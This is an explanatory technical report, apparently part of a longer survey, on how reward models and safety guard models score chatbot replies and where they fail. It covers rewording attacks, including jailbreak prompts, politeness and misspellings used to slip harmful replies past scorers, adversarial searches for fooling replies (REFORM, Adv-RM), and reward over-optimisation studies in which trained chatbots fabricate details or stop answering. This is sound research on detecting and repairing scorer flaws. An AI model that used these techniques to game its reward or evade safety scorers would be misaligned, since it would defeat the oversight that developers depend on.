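The *BeaverTails* data allow a rough comparison. The cost model trained on them had an accuracy of 95.6% in placing held-out replies on the correct side of zero. In the *RealGuard* comparison, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 67.7% on *BeaverTails* and Roblox Guard had 87.6%. Besides the difference in metrics, the cost model had learned from the same annotators' labels, an advantage the guards may not have had, so the comparison shows the value of matching labels more than that of either type of scorer.

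### Choosing a scorer for the job

A reward model is the natural choice for ranking several replies to one prompt, and pairwise or best-of-N accuracy is the right test. Its scores only need to be comparable within that prompt. It can also rank one reply above another when a guard model would label both safe. Before relying on a reward model, a developer should check it on pairs in which neither reply is a refusal and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a high score on the safety part of RewardBench 2 doesn't show how the model performs on either.

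A reward model is poorly suited to applying a written policy because it learns its annotators' preferences, and changing a rule means collecting new comparisons and retraining. Some guard models take the policy as input along with the conversation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, a model card, gives the example of a company that forbids investment advice. The developer writes that rule into the prompt, and the guard judges whether a reply recommending Bitcoin breaks it. The guard can also write out its reasoning first, which takes longer but lets a reviewer see which rule it applied. The card gives no accuracy figures, so developers would have to test such a guard on their own policy.

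Flagging live traffic requires a classifier with a threshold chosen on labelled examples. A guard or a cost model can be used for this, but a plain reward model can be used only after the same test on labelled examples. The relevant measure is recall at the highest false-positive rate the service can tolerate. Artificial Analysis advises social and creative products to favour specificity and accept some misses, and clinical or child-safety products to favour recall and accept more false alarms. It also notes that a service may have to hold back a reply until the guard has finished checking it. A reward model has a small speed advantage over guards that write out their reasoning, because it processes the reply once and returns a number.

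A developer who generates several candidate replies can use a guard model to discard any that break the policy and a reward model to rank the rest. Without the guard model, the reward model would still rank one reply highest even if every candidate were harmful.

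## Changes of wording that move the score but not the harm

RewardBench and RMB test reward models on replies as a person or a chatbot first wrote them. A reward model may score a reworded reply differently even though it is just as harmful as the original. A harmful reply may then gain enough points to pass as safe, or a safe reply may lose enough to be flagged as harmful.

### How tone can stand in for harm

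The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the network scores the preferred reply higher, whatever the network used to tell the two replies apart. The loss has no term for harm, so if the harmful replies in the training data also tend to be rude, the network can lower its loss by giving rude replies lower scores. Researchers call a link like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, a spurious correlation.

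Suppose the more harmful reply is also the ruder one in 90% of the training pairs, and the more polite one in the other 10%. Suppose the network can also judge what the replies contain, but picks the safer one from content alone only 80% of the time, and that the two clues go wrong independently. The loss is lowest when each clue moves the gap between the scores by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

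tone: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

content: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

When the clues conflict, the polite reply scores 0.81 points higher, which corresponds to a 69% predicted chance that it is the safer one. That probability is correct for pairs like those in training. The network also ranks 90% of held-out pairs from the same collection correctly, so an ordinary test reveals no problem.

Accuracy falls when the link between tone and harm changes. It drops to 80% if both replies in every pair have the same tone, and to zero if the harmful reply is always the polite one, even though the network scores content as well as before. Someone who wants a harmful reply to pass can therefore make it polite.

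*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reward models are especially prone to this. Human comparisons are expensive, so the training sets are usually small and a network can easily learn their quirks. Reward models also have to score a much wider range of text than they were trained on, including replies from chatbots trained to get high scores. One familiar quirk is that reward models learn to reward length itself, because people often prefer longer replies. The bias towards refusals is another.

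### What one preference model rewards

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) looks inside a reward model to see which features it uses. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) comparisons. At each layer, it represents a token as a list of about 4,000 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as swearing. For the study, Jannik Brinkmann trained one autoencoder for each of six layers, with about 32,000 features each.

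The search for the features that matter most to the score had four steps:

1. Score the HH pairs and keep the 2,000 with the largest gaps between the two replies.
2. Estimate, with a cheap approximation, how much the score would change if each feature were missing, and keep the 300 with the largest effects.
3. Remove those 300 one at a time and measure the actual change.
4. Read the text that activates the strongest features, guess what they respond to, and write new replies to test the guess.

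Admitting ignorance, repeating earlier text and including a web address all lowered the score. Exchanging thanks raised it, and so did conceding that the user was right and the chatbot wrong. In one pair, removing the feature for "I don't know" raised a reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02. That increase of 1.23 is almost as much as the average gap between preferred and rejected replies in the model's training data, which was 1.36.

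These features have little to do with harm, since a chatbot can exchange thanks before or after saying anything. However, Riggs tested them mostly on short replies to trivia questions. The study shows that manners and stock phrases move this model's score, but it doesn't measure how much they would raise the score of a dangerous reply.

A reader of the study then counted phrases in the HH training data, which shows where two of the habits probably came from.

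| Text found in only one reply of the pair | Pairs where people preferred that reply | Pairs where people rejected it | Score change that fits these counts best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web address | 199 | 940 | −1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | −0.33 |

The last column applies the log-odds rule from the tone example. A scorer with no other information about a pair would minimise its loss by subtracting 1.55 points for a web address, because ln(199/940) is −1.55. Annotators may well have had good reasons to prefer responses without one, since a chatbot of that period could not look anything up and probably invented many of the addresses. But a network that can't distinguish real addresses from invented ones can't penalise the invented ones without also penalising the real ones.

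The study has limits. Removing the features Riggs found usually eliminated only part of the difference in score between two replies, although it cancelled the whole gain for two replies in the test of exchanged thanks. For some features, such as those that respond to famous names and film titles, Riggs found no edit that changed the score as expected. The model was also weak, and Riggs would have been very surprised to find the same faults in the reward model behind ChatGPT.

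One reader questioned whether the method beats reading high-scoring replies, guessing what they share and editing a reply to check, which is how AI companies already find biases such as the one toward longer replies. Riggs answered that a list of features also shows what else an edit has changed. Someone who shortens a reply to test for length may also remove its final full stop, and punctuation also affects this model's score.

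The other objection was that the hand-written test replies don't resemble anything a chatbot trained on the HH data would produce, so the model might score ordinary replies in a subtler way. The study could have checked this on the 199 pairs in which people preferred the reply with the web address, but it did not. If the model ranks most of those pairs correctly, it has learned more than to score web addresses low.

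### Outputs with labels

ArmoRM, the reward model that led the RewardBench ranking in 2024, computes 19 outputs with names such as helpfulness, safety, honesty and verbosity, then combines them into one score with weights that depend on the prompt. In principle, a developer could read the safety output alone instead of having to infer what moved the combined score. An informal audit, posted online in 2026 without peer review, tested whether the outputs measure what their names suggest.

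The audit first trained a simple classifier to predict, from the numbers that ArmoRM computes at the end of a reply, whether each output was above or below its median. The classifier was right 87.7% of the time for the safety output and at least 73.8% of the time for every output. Its accuracy was almost bound to be high, because ArmoRM calculates each output as a weighted sum of those same numbers. A classifier that used all of them could reproduce the output nearly perfectly. This one used a compressed version, which presumably explains the shortfall. Since the 87.7% only measures how well the classifier can recover ArmoRM's safety output, it isn't evidence that the output measures safety.

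Comparing the outputs with human judgements is a better test. On 800 HH pairs, the safety output was higher for the preferred reply 52.0% of the time, and the helpfulness output 42.9%. Of the 19 outputs, only readability, at 71.1%, passed the audit's 65% threshold. But on RewardBench, the safety output was higher for the correct reply 85.1% of the time, and 17 outputs passed.

The audit attributes the poor results to the HH pairs, in which the replies differ in many ways at once, and the verbosity results support this. The verbosity output agreed with people's choices on 39.0% of the HH pairs, but it picked the wordier reply in 95.0% of 200 pairs that differed mainly in wordiness. People don't choose replies for being wordy. The explanation is weaker for the safety output, because many HH workers were choosing by harm. Their choices are noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them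 only about 63% of the time, but the safety output's 52.0% agreement is low even by that standard. The 800 pairs were the first in the file, not a random sample, so they may not represent the rest.

The safety output also responds to qualities other than safety. In 200 pairs chosen because one reply was clearly more helpful while accuracy, coherence, complexity and length were similar, the safety output was higher for the more helpful reply 71% of the time. The helpfulness output was higher for that reply 67% of the time, a difference too small to show that it did worse. Across replies in general, the safety and honesty outputs had a rank correlation of 0.86. A developer can't tell from a high safety output whether the reply is safe or just good in some other way.

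### Editing replies to explain a score

Researchers can also study a reward model without looking inside it. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) uses a chatbot such as GPT-4 to rewrite a reply so that it differs in one named attribute, then checks whether the reward model's preference changes. If a change in tone reverses the preference and a change in accuracy doesn't, the result shows which attribute affected the preference, in terms anyone can understand.

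Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) argue in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that the weakness of this approach is that someone has to name the attributes first. A scorer's quirks depend on its architecture and training as well as on the preferences it learned, so a list that suits one scorer may miss another's faults. When they used the method to look for wrongly scored replies, it found plenty of rejected replies that scored too high but did poorly at finding preferred replies that scored too low. Random changes produced the same pattern. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because contrastive explanations are meant to help people understand a scorer, not to collect its mistakes in bulk.

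### How much accuracy falls after rewording

An ideal scorer would give a reply and its paraphrase nearly the same score. This standard is hard to apply strictly, because a change that preserves the meaning can still make a reply slightly worse. Stray quotation marks, for example, make its style worse. Wu and colleagues therefore usually made the same change to both replies in a pair and checked whether the scorer still ranked the better one higher, as it should when both have the same flaw.

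They applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from the original RewardBench. Some used fixed templates that keep the wording but add irrelevant text or odd spacing. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases by a language model, translation into another language and back, and speech recognition errors. A third group targeted particular subjects. For safety, the team added known jailbreak prompts (text meant to stop a chatbot from refusing) to the requests, to see whether a scorer would then prefer the harmful answer.

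All ten reward models tested, which were among the best on RewardBench, lost accuracy. The harsher changes often pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, as the tone example would predict when the feature a model relies on most becomes misleading. Everyday noise also caused large drops. Larger models were about as fragile as smaller ones, as were models that write a verdict compared with those that return a number.

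The changes also altered the ranking of the models. Of the seven models, out of ten, that return a number, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which has the highest safety score in the RewardBench 2 paper, reverses its preference after a rewording that changes a few words but keeps the meaning.

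In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution presents the final answer in one format and every wrong solution uses another, so a reward model can choose correctly by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the high scores on those pairs must therefore have come from recognising the format. They didn't tailor any of their changes to a particular model, and they expect that changes learned against a specific model would lower accuracy more.

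These figures understate the problem for anyone who uses a threshold. Some changes hardly affected the ranking but moved the scores drastically, which could push a single reply across the threshold.

Average scores have the same weakness. Suppose a stylistic habit adds 1.2 points to a reply's score, about as much as the largest effect in Riggs's example, and the share of replies with that habit is 13 percentage points higher for one chatbot than for another. Their averages will differ by about 0.16 points even if the two are equally safe. The four versions of OPT-350M that Pant compared had averages within 0.16 points of one another. The two scorers use different scales, so this comparison only illustrates how a small difference in style could produce a gap like that.

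### Training a scorer on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to train a sturdier scorer. They used HelpSteer2, in which people rated single replies, and had a language model paraphrase each one. If s is the human rating of reply y to prompt x, and ỹ is the paraphrase, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the reply and its paraphrase, and is weighted by α, which the team set to 10. They compared this "regularised" scorer with one trained on the first term alone. The table gives the accuracy of both on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered ones.

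| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Regularised, original | Regularised, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat, hard cases | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

In every part, the regularised scorer is less accurate on the original pairs, but its accuracy falls less when the pairs are altered. Outside safety, it is also the more accurate scorer on the altered pairs. The benefit extends to kinds of change that were not in its training data, including some that look nothing like paraphrase. Adding the paraphrases to the training data as extra examples is simpler but helps less.

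For safety, the regularised scorer is less accurate than the standard one both before and after the changes. Its accuracy falls by 5.8 points instead of 9.2, but only because it started lower, and it ends at 73.1%, 2.2 points behind the standard scorer. A developer who looked only at the size of the drop would choose the less accurate model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause, because HelpSteer2 has no examples devoted to safety. But it has none devoted to coding or arithmetic either, and regularisation helped there.

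In the safety part, paraphrasing alone lowered the standard scorer's accuracy by 11.8 points and the regularised scorer's by 3.9. Subtracting these drops from their accuracies on the original pairs gives about 73% and 75%, so the regularised scorer is probably more accurate on paraphrases, though it is less accurate on the other changes. Safety was the only part in which paraphrasing hurt the standard scorer more than the other changes did on average. This is worrying because people reword things all the time without trying to fool a scorer.

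The regularised scorer also chose better replies, according to a language model judge. The judge preferred its results in up to 59% of comparisons when each scorer picked the best of 64 replies or supplied the replies used to train a chatbot. The judge assessed general quality rather than safety, and it belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the paraphrases.

### Searching for replies that the scorer gets wrong

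Paraphrases are a general remedy, chosen without knowing where a particular scorer is weak. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses the scorer itself to find its weak points, looking for preferred replies that score too low and rejected replies that score too high.

To find acceptable replies that score low, REFORM starts with a chatbot trained to write the sort of reply that people prefer. As the chatbot writes, the method considers only continuations to which the chatbot already gives a high probability, and among those it favours the ones that lower the reward model's score. The chatbot's training should keep the reply acceptable even as its score falls. To find unacceptable replies that score high, the method uses a chatbot trained on the same comparisons with the preferences flipped, and favours continuations that raise the score.

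One of the paper's examples involves a request for help with a crime. Both replies in the original pair helped. The search produced a refusal with erratic capitals and spelling, which scored −1.21, while the less preferred of the two original replies scored 2.08. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give a predicted probability of 96% that people would prefer the helpful reply to the refusal.

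The repair then takes four steps:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are those the scorer ranks most confidently. Earlier work by Pathmanathan and others suggests that such pairs have the most influence on what a reward model learns.
2. Generate new versions of the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs.
3. Keep only the versions that really do reverse the scorer's ranking.
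4. Add them to the original data with the correct ranking, and train a new reward model from scratch on everything.

No one checks the new labels. The method assumes that a reply from the well-behaved chatbot is still the better one, however strange it looks. In the experiments, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated how well the new replies kept their original character. REFORM did better than both rival methods on preferred replies and about as well on rejected ones. A wider search found more rejected replies with inflated scores, but the replies were less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the search narrow. They suggest that people could label the new replies before a developer trains on them.

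Different scorers had different faults. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to a scorer built on Qwen 2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, they found failures that involved switching between languages, but they did not find these in a scorer built on the smaller Mistral 7B. Nobody had set the search to try other languages, so this supports the case against relying on a fixed list of attributes.

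### What the REFORM repair achieves

Pathmanathan and Huang trained scorers on 42,537 pairs from the HH data and 75,077 from *BeaverTails*, and tested each on 512 held-out examples. A language model then altered the test replies in four ways:

- adding unnecessary length;
- putting harmful words in capitals;
- repeating harmful phrases;
- misspelling harmful words.

The ordinary scorers lost accuracy under these changes, and the repaired ones lost less on average. In the version they published in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35% to 45% for the Mistral and Qwen scorers. They measure the loss in relative terms, so a scorer that goes from ranking 60% of pairs correctly to 48% has dropped by 20%. If the improvement means that the drop shrinks by 35% to 45%, which is the natural reading, a 20% drop would become 11% to 13%.

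The exception was capitalization, on which the repaired scorers did slightly worse than the ordinary ones. This is odd because the search had produced replies with strange capitals, including the refusal described above, so the new training data should have covered them. The paper does not explain the result.

The test also covers only one of the two kinds of error. According to the paper's formula, only the preferred reply changes, so the test measures how often a blemish pushes the less harmful reply below the more harmful one. That matters to a moderator who wants to avoid false alarms. The test doesn't measure how often a change of wording lifts a harmful reply above a safe one, which is what someone trying to evade the scorer would want. REFORM does train on rejected replies with inflated scores, so it may reduce this second kind of error too, but the four-change test can't confirm that.

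### What the repair costs

On unaltered replies, the repaired scorers were almost as accurate as before.

| Test data | Ordinary scorer | Repaired scorer |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| *BeaverTails* | 68.75% | 67.01% |

With 512 test examples, the losses amount to about three pairs on HH and nine on BeaverTails. Both could be due to chance, although a test of this size could also miss a real loss of a point or two. The starting accuracies are also modest. A relative drop of only 21% would reduce an HH scorer that starts at 63.28% to guessing, so even the smaller drops after the repair can remove much of its advantage.

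Training from scratch appears to be necessary. Pathmanathan and Huang also tried training the existing *BeaverTails* scorer further on the new examples alone. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell to 51.51%, and a variant designed to keep the network close to its original state reached only 52.32%. At least with these methods, a developer therefore can't quickly fix a scorer each time someone finds a new weakness.

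The repair also changes the scale of the scores. The repaired *BeaverTails* scorer gave fewer very low scores to rejected replies. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the affected replies tended to contain misleading surface features, so the old scores had probably been too harsh. But moderators watch for very low scores, and a threshold chosen for the old scorer would flag fewer replies on the new one. Anyone who adopts a repaired scorer has to choose the threshold again using labelled replies.

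Pathmanathan and Huang say that REFORM may not make a scorer robust to every change, such as paraphrases in different styles. Its search finds examples of failure without explaining them, and no search through possible texts can find them all. Pathmanathan and Huang think a guarantee of robustness would have to apply to the network's internal representation of a reply, where many wordings of the same content might lie close together.

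## What happens when a model is optimised against the score

A developer who trains a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model unintentionally finds the same kind of mistakes that REFORM searches for, because the highest-scoring replies include the ones that the reward model overrates most.

Suppose a harmlessness scorer rates 99 of every 100 replies correctly, but the hundredth is harmful and gets a higher score than every safe reply. A test on randomly drawn replies would show an error rate of 1%. If a chatbot writes n replies to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score, that reply is harmful whenever at least one of the n is overrated, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^n. Without any change to the scorer or the chatbot, this probability rises from 1% for a single reply to 15% for 16 replies, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

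Real errors are usually smaller than this, and many lower a reply's score. But an error that raises a reply's score always makes it more likely to be selected, so selected replies are, on average, overrated more than replies in general. This is also why a scorer overrates a chatbot whose replies it helped to select. Over-optimisation begins when a developer keeps raising the score after real quality has stopped improving.

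### Two strengths of search

Best-of-n sampling is the weaker search because it leaves the chatbot's weights fixed and only chooses among n replies that the chatbot might have written anyway. It can make a reply at most n times as likely as before, so if the chatbot would write a particular overrated reply once in a billion attempts, best-of-16 will almost never produce it.

RLHF has no such limit. Each update makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the updated chatbot writes the next batch of replies, so each update builds on the last. After hundreds of updates, the chatbot may routinely write replies that the original would almost never have written. These replies are out of distribution for the reward model if it learned from comparisons of the original chatbot's replies.

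Researchers measure how far a policy has moved with the KL divergence. For each reply the new policy writes, they take the natural logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and then average over replies. The unit is the nat, and identical policies are 0 nats apart. For best-of-n sampling there is a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper limit on the divergence, not an exact value.

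### The curves for true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a chatbot's replies changes as it is optimised against a reward model. People would have had to judge an enormous number of replies, so the OpenAI researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score counts as true quality here because it determined which reply was labelled better in each training pair.

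As the optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the averages well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. α sets how much the gold score rises per unit of distance at first, and β sets how quickly that benefit shrinks as d grows. Both constants depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on, and they differ between the two methods.

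For best-of-n sampling, the curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/(2β), where the curve's height is α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gain there is 1 standard deviation. By the formula for KL, 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 replies.

| Replies to choose from | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
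|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, choosing from 60,000 replies gives about the same quality as choosing from 4, though the proxy score of the chosen reply keeps rising as the number of replies grows. Choosing from 16, the number Bai and colleagues mostly used, already gives 90% of the maximum gain.

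For reinforcement learning, the same step gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the later results well, which is much better evidence for it than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results.

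Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gain or the same decline. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL distance that is safe for one method is safe for the other. When compared at equal proxy scores, the two methods had more similar curves, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak in quality. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but quality peaked at nearly the same distance for both.

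The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice from 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and its top choice from 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole sentence above the right answer, so it too is only a stand-in for quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people also sometimes choose replies that only appear to be what they want, and that this experiment can't measure the harm from optimising towards those choices.

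### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. When quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves, as in the earlier calculation for the best of 16 replies, a fixed fraction of any gain in score is real on average:

fraction = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

True quality would then keep rising for as long as the score does.

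Something must therefore change as the chatbot moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the reward model fails on text unlike its training data. Suppose the training replies all had between 50 and 300 words, and the longer reply in each pair was always better. The reward model could learn that longer replies are better at any length. A chatbot that then learned to write 2,000-word replies would get very high scores for text that nobody wants to read. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such failures, and the shortfall in α to noise.

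A chatbot could also actively manipulate the scorer. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do this, and warned against extrapolating the curves to models that can.

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which in these experiments worked like stopping training early. The chatbot ended up closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, its replies were no better than those of a chatbot trained without the penalty. The team cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

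### What later work has confirmed and changed

Too much optimisation can also lower quality in direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained chatbots of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones written by people. Quality rose and then fell as the chatbots moved further from their starting point. Those with the loosest limits on distance did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. In contrast to the earlier result on chatbot size, the smallest chatbot declined soonest. This may be because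 in DPO the chatbot also serves as the reward model.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the optimised chatbot's replies and train a new reward model on them. Under some simplifying assumptions, the 2022 formula predicts that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final quality. The gain from each extra round shrinks, from 0.69βd for the second to 0.29βd for the fourth.

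Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this with a small chatbot, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most variants the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones.

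Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever quantity is smaller limits the gain. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more real improvement and risks a decline. On this rule, doubling the safe distance in nats takes the square of the data, for example 360,000 comparisons instead of 600, and the gain rises by only about 41%.

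To check how the peak gain depends on the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, then used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 replies. The square root of ln M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, ln M itself fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly. They have not tested the rule with human preferences or with reinforcement learning.

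A better test score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable when a chatbot is optimised against it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), on validation data, reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict beat those that answer directly, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a chatbot trains against them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compared three scorers in a best-of-n test, with n up to 405. The standard Bradley-Terry scorer gave its chosen replies higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored those replies below the ones the other two chose.

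### A plateau that hides a change in behaviour

The largest change to the 2022 findings comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested newer open models with an ordinary KL penalty. The gold score rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing, never falling more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. This is compatible with the earlier curves, because most of the 2022 experiments had no KL penalty, and a penalty that works like early stopping can halt the chatbot near the peak. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell further.

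The reward model's score kept rising through the plateau. To measure how much of the rise was hollow, the team put both scores on the same scale and computed

1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score).

A value of 0 means that all the gain is real, and 1 means that none of it is. At the end of training, the four combinations of chatbot and reward model had values of 0.41 to 0.66. In one run, the value rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, so stopping early would have avoided most of the gain that was not real.

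The rest of the score came from different sources depending on the reward model. The team trained chatbots built on Qwen and Llama, two families of open models, against reward models built on the same families. It then asked the chatbots ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Chatbot | Reward model it trained against | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
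|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | none yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confidently stated specifics, so chatbots trained against it made things up. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to replies that looked diligent, so chatbots trained against it stopped answering questions and explained how to look up the answers instead. Neither reward model could detect whether an answer was correct. Both were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs, so this standard test did not show which behaviour each would produce in training.

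The chatbots were small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Still, a chatbot can keep changing after its quality curve flattens. Lambert similarly writes in his textbook that too much RLHF can leave a chatbot wordy, sycophantic or rigid even when no measurement shows over-optimisation.

### Adv-RM, a deliberate search for failures

Ordinary training comes across a scorer's mistakes as a by-product. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a chatbot for the sole purpose of finding them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, where REFORM needs only the one under test. It searches for replies that the target rates high and the second model rates low:

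1. Collect ordinary chatbot replies to a prompt and take the target's average score for them as a threshold.
2. Train an attacking chatbot with reinforcement learning. If its reply beats the threshold, its reward is the target's score minus λ times the second model's score. If not, it gets a lower reward than any reply that does.
3. Keep a reply only if it beats the threshold and the gap between the two models is far larger than for ordinary replies, by at least 1.96 standard deviations.

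The experiments used a weight λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model matters more than a very high score from the target. With equal weights, the search can settle on good replies that both models score highly, with one score merely higher than the other.

The team first tested the method with a gold model instead of people. Under the strict rule, the target failed if it scored a reply above average while the gold model scored the same reply more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts. Using equal weights cut this to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

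Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary replies (−0.05), but a strong negative one for the attacking chatbot's replies (−0.70). A large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, while a small one is almost no help in judging which reply is better.

For comparison, the researchers over-optimised a chatbot in the ordinary way, by training it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. It produced strict failures on only 1% to 3% of prompts. Many of its replies were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM shows how badly a scorer can fail under a determined search for its flaws, and those failures are much worse than a developer would usually get by training for too long.

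The main test used three leading reward models of the time. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced which reply, judged 50 samples per method for each reward model. They confirmed a failure when they preferred the reply that the reward model had scored lower.

| Reward model | Confirmed by people | Confirmed by DeepSeek-R1 | Confirmed by Llama 405B | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
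| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | gibberish in the middle of a long reply |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | leaving out punctuation |

With samples this small, the difference between 83% and 79% is not meaningful, but all three rates are far above the 13% to 24% that people confirmed for the rival methods. The largest model was no safer than the 70-billion-parameter one.

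Checking one model with another is risky, as the 24% in the second row shows. Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people saw in a reward model from its own family. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such judges may misjudge the same replies as the reward model.

The attacks mostly failed to transfer. Replies that fooled one reward model had only a weak effect across the Skywork model and the others, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. Checking a score with an unrelated model can therefore help expose an attack, and ensembles, which combine several scorers, rely on the same idea. The weak transfer also means that developers can't test a new reward model by reusing replies that fooled an old one.

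Newer reward models still have this problem. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 scored meaningless text above reference answers from GPT-5.

### What the Adv-RM repair achieved

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each reply the search has found with an ordinary reply that the reward model scores above average. They label the ordinary reply as better, so no person needs to read the pair. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After a second round, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the chatbot trained with the reward model worse, probably because the examples resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

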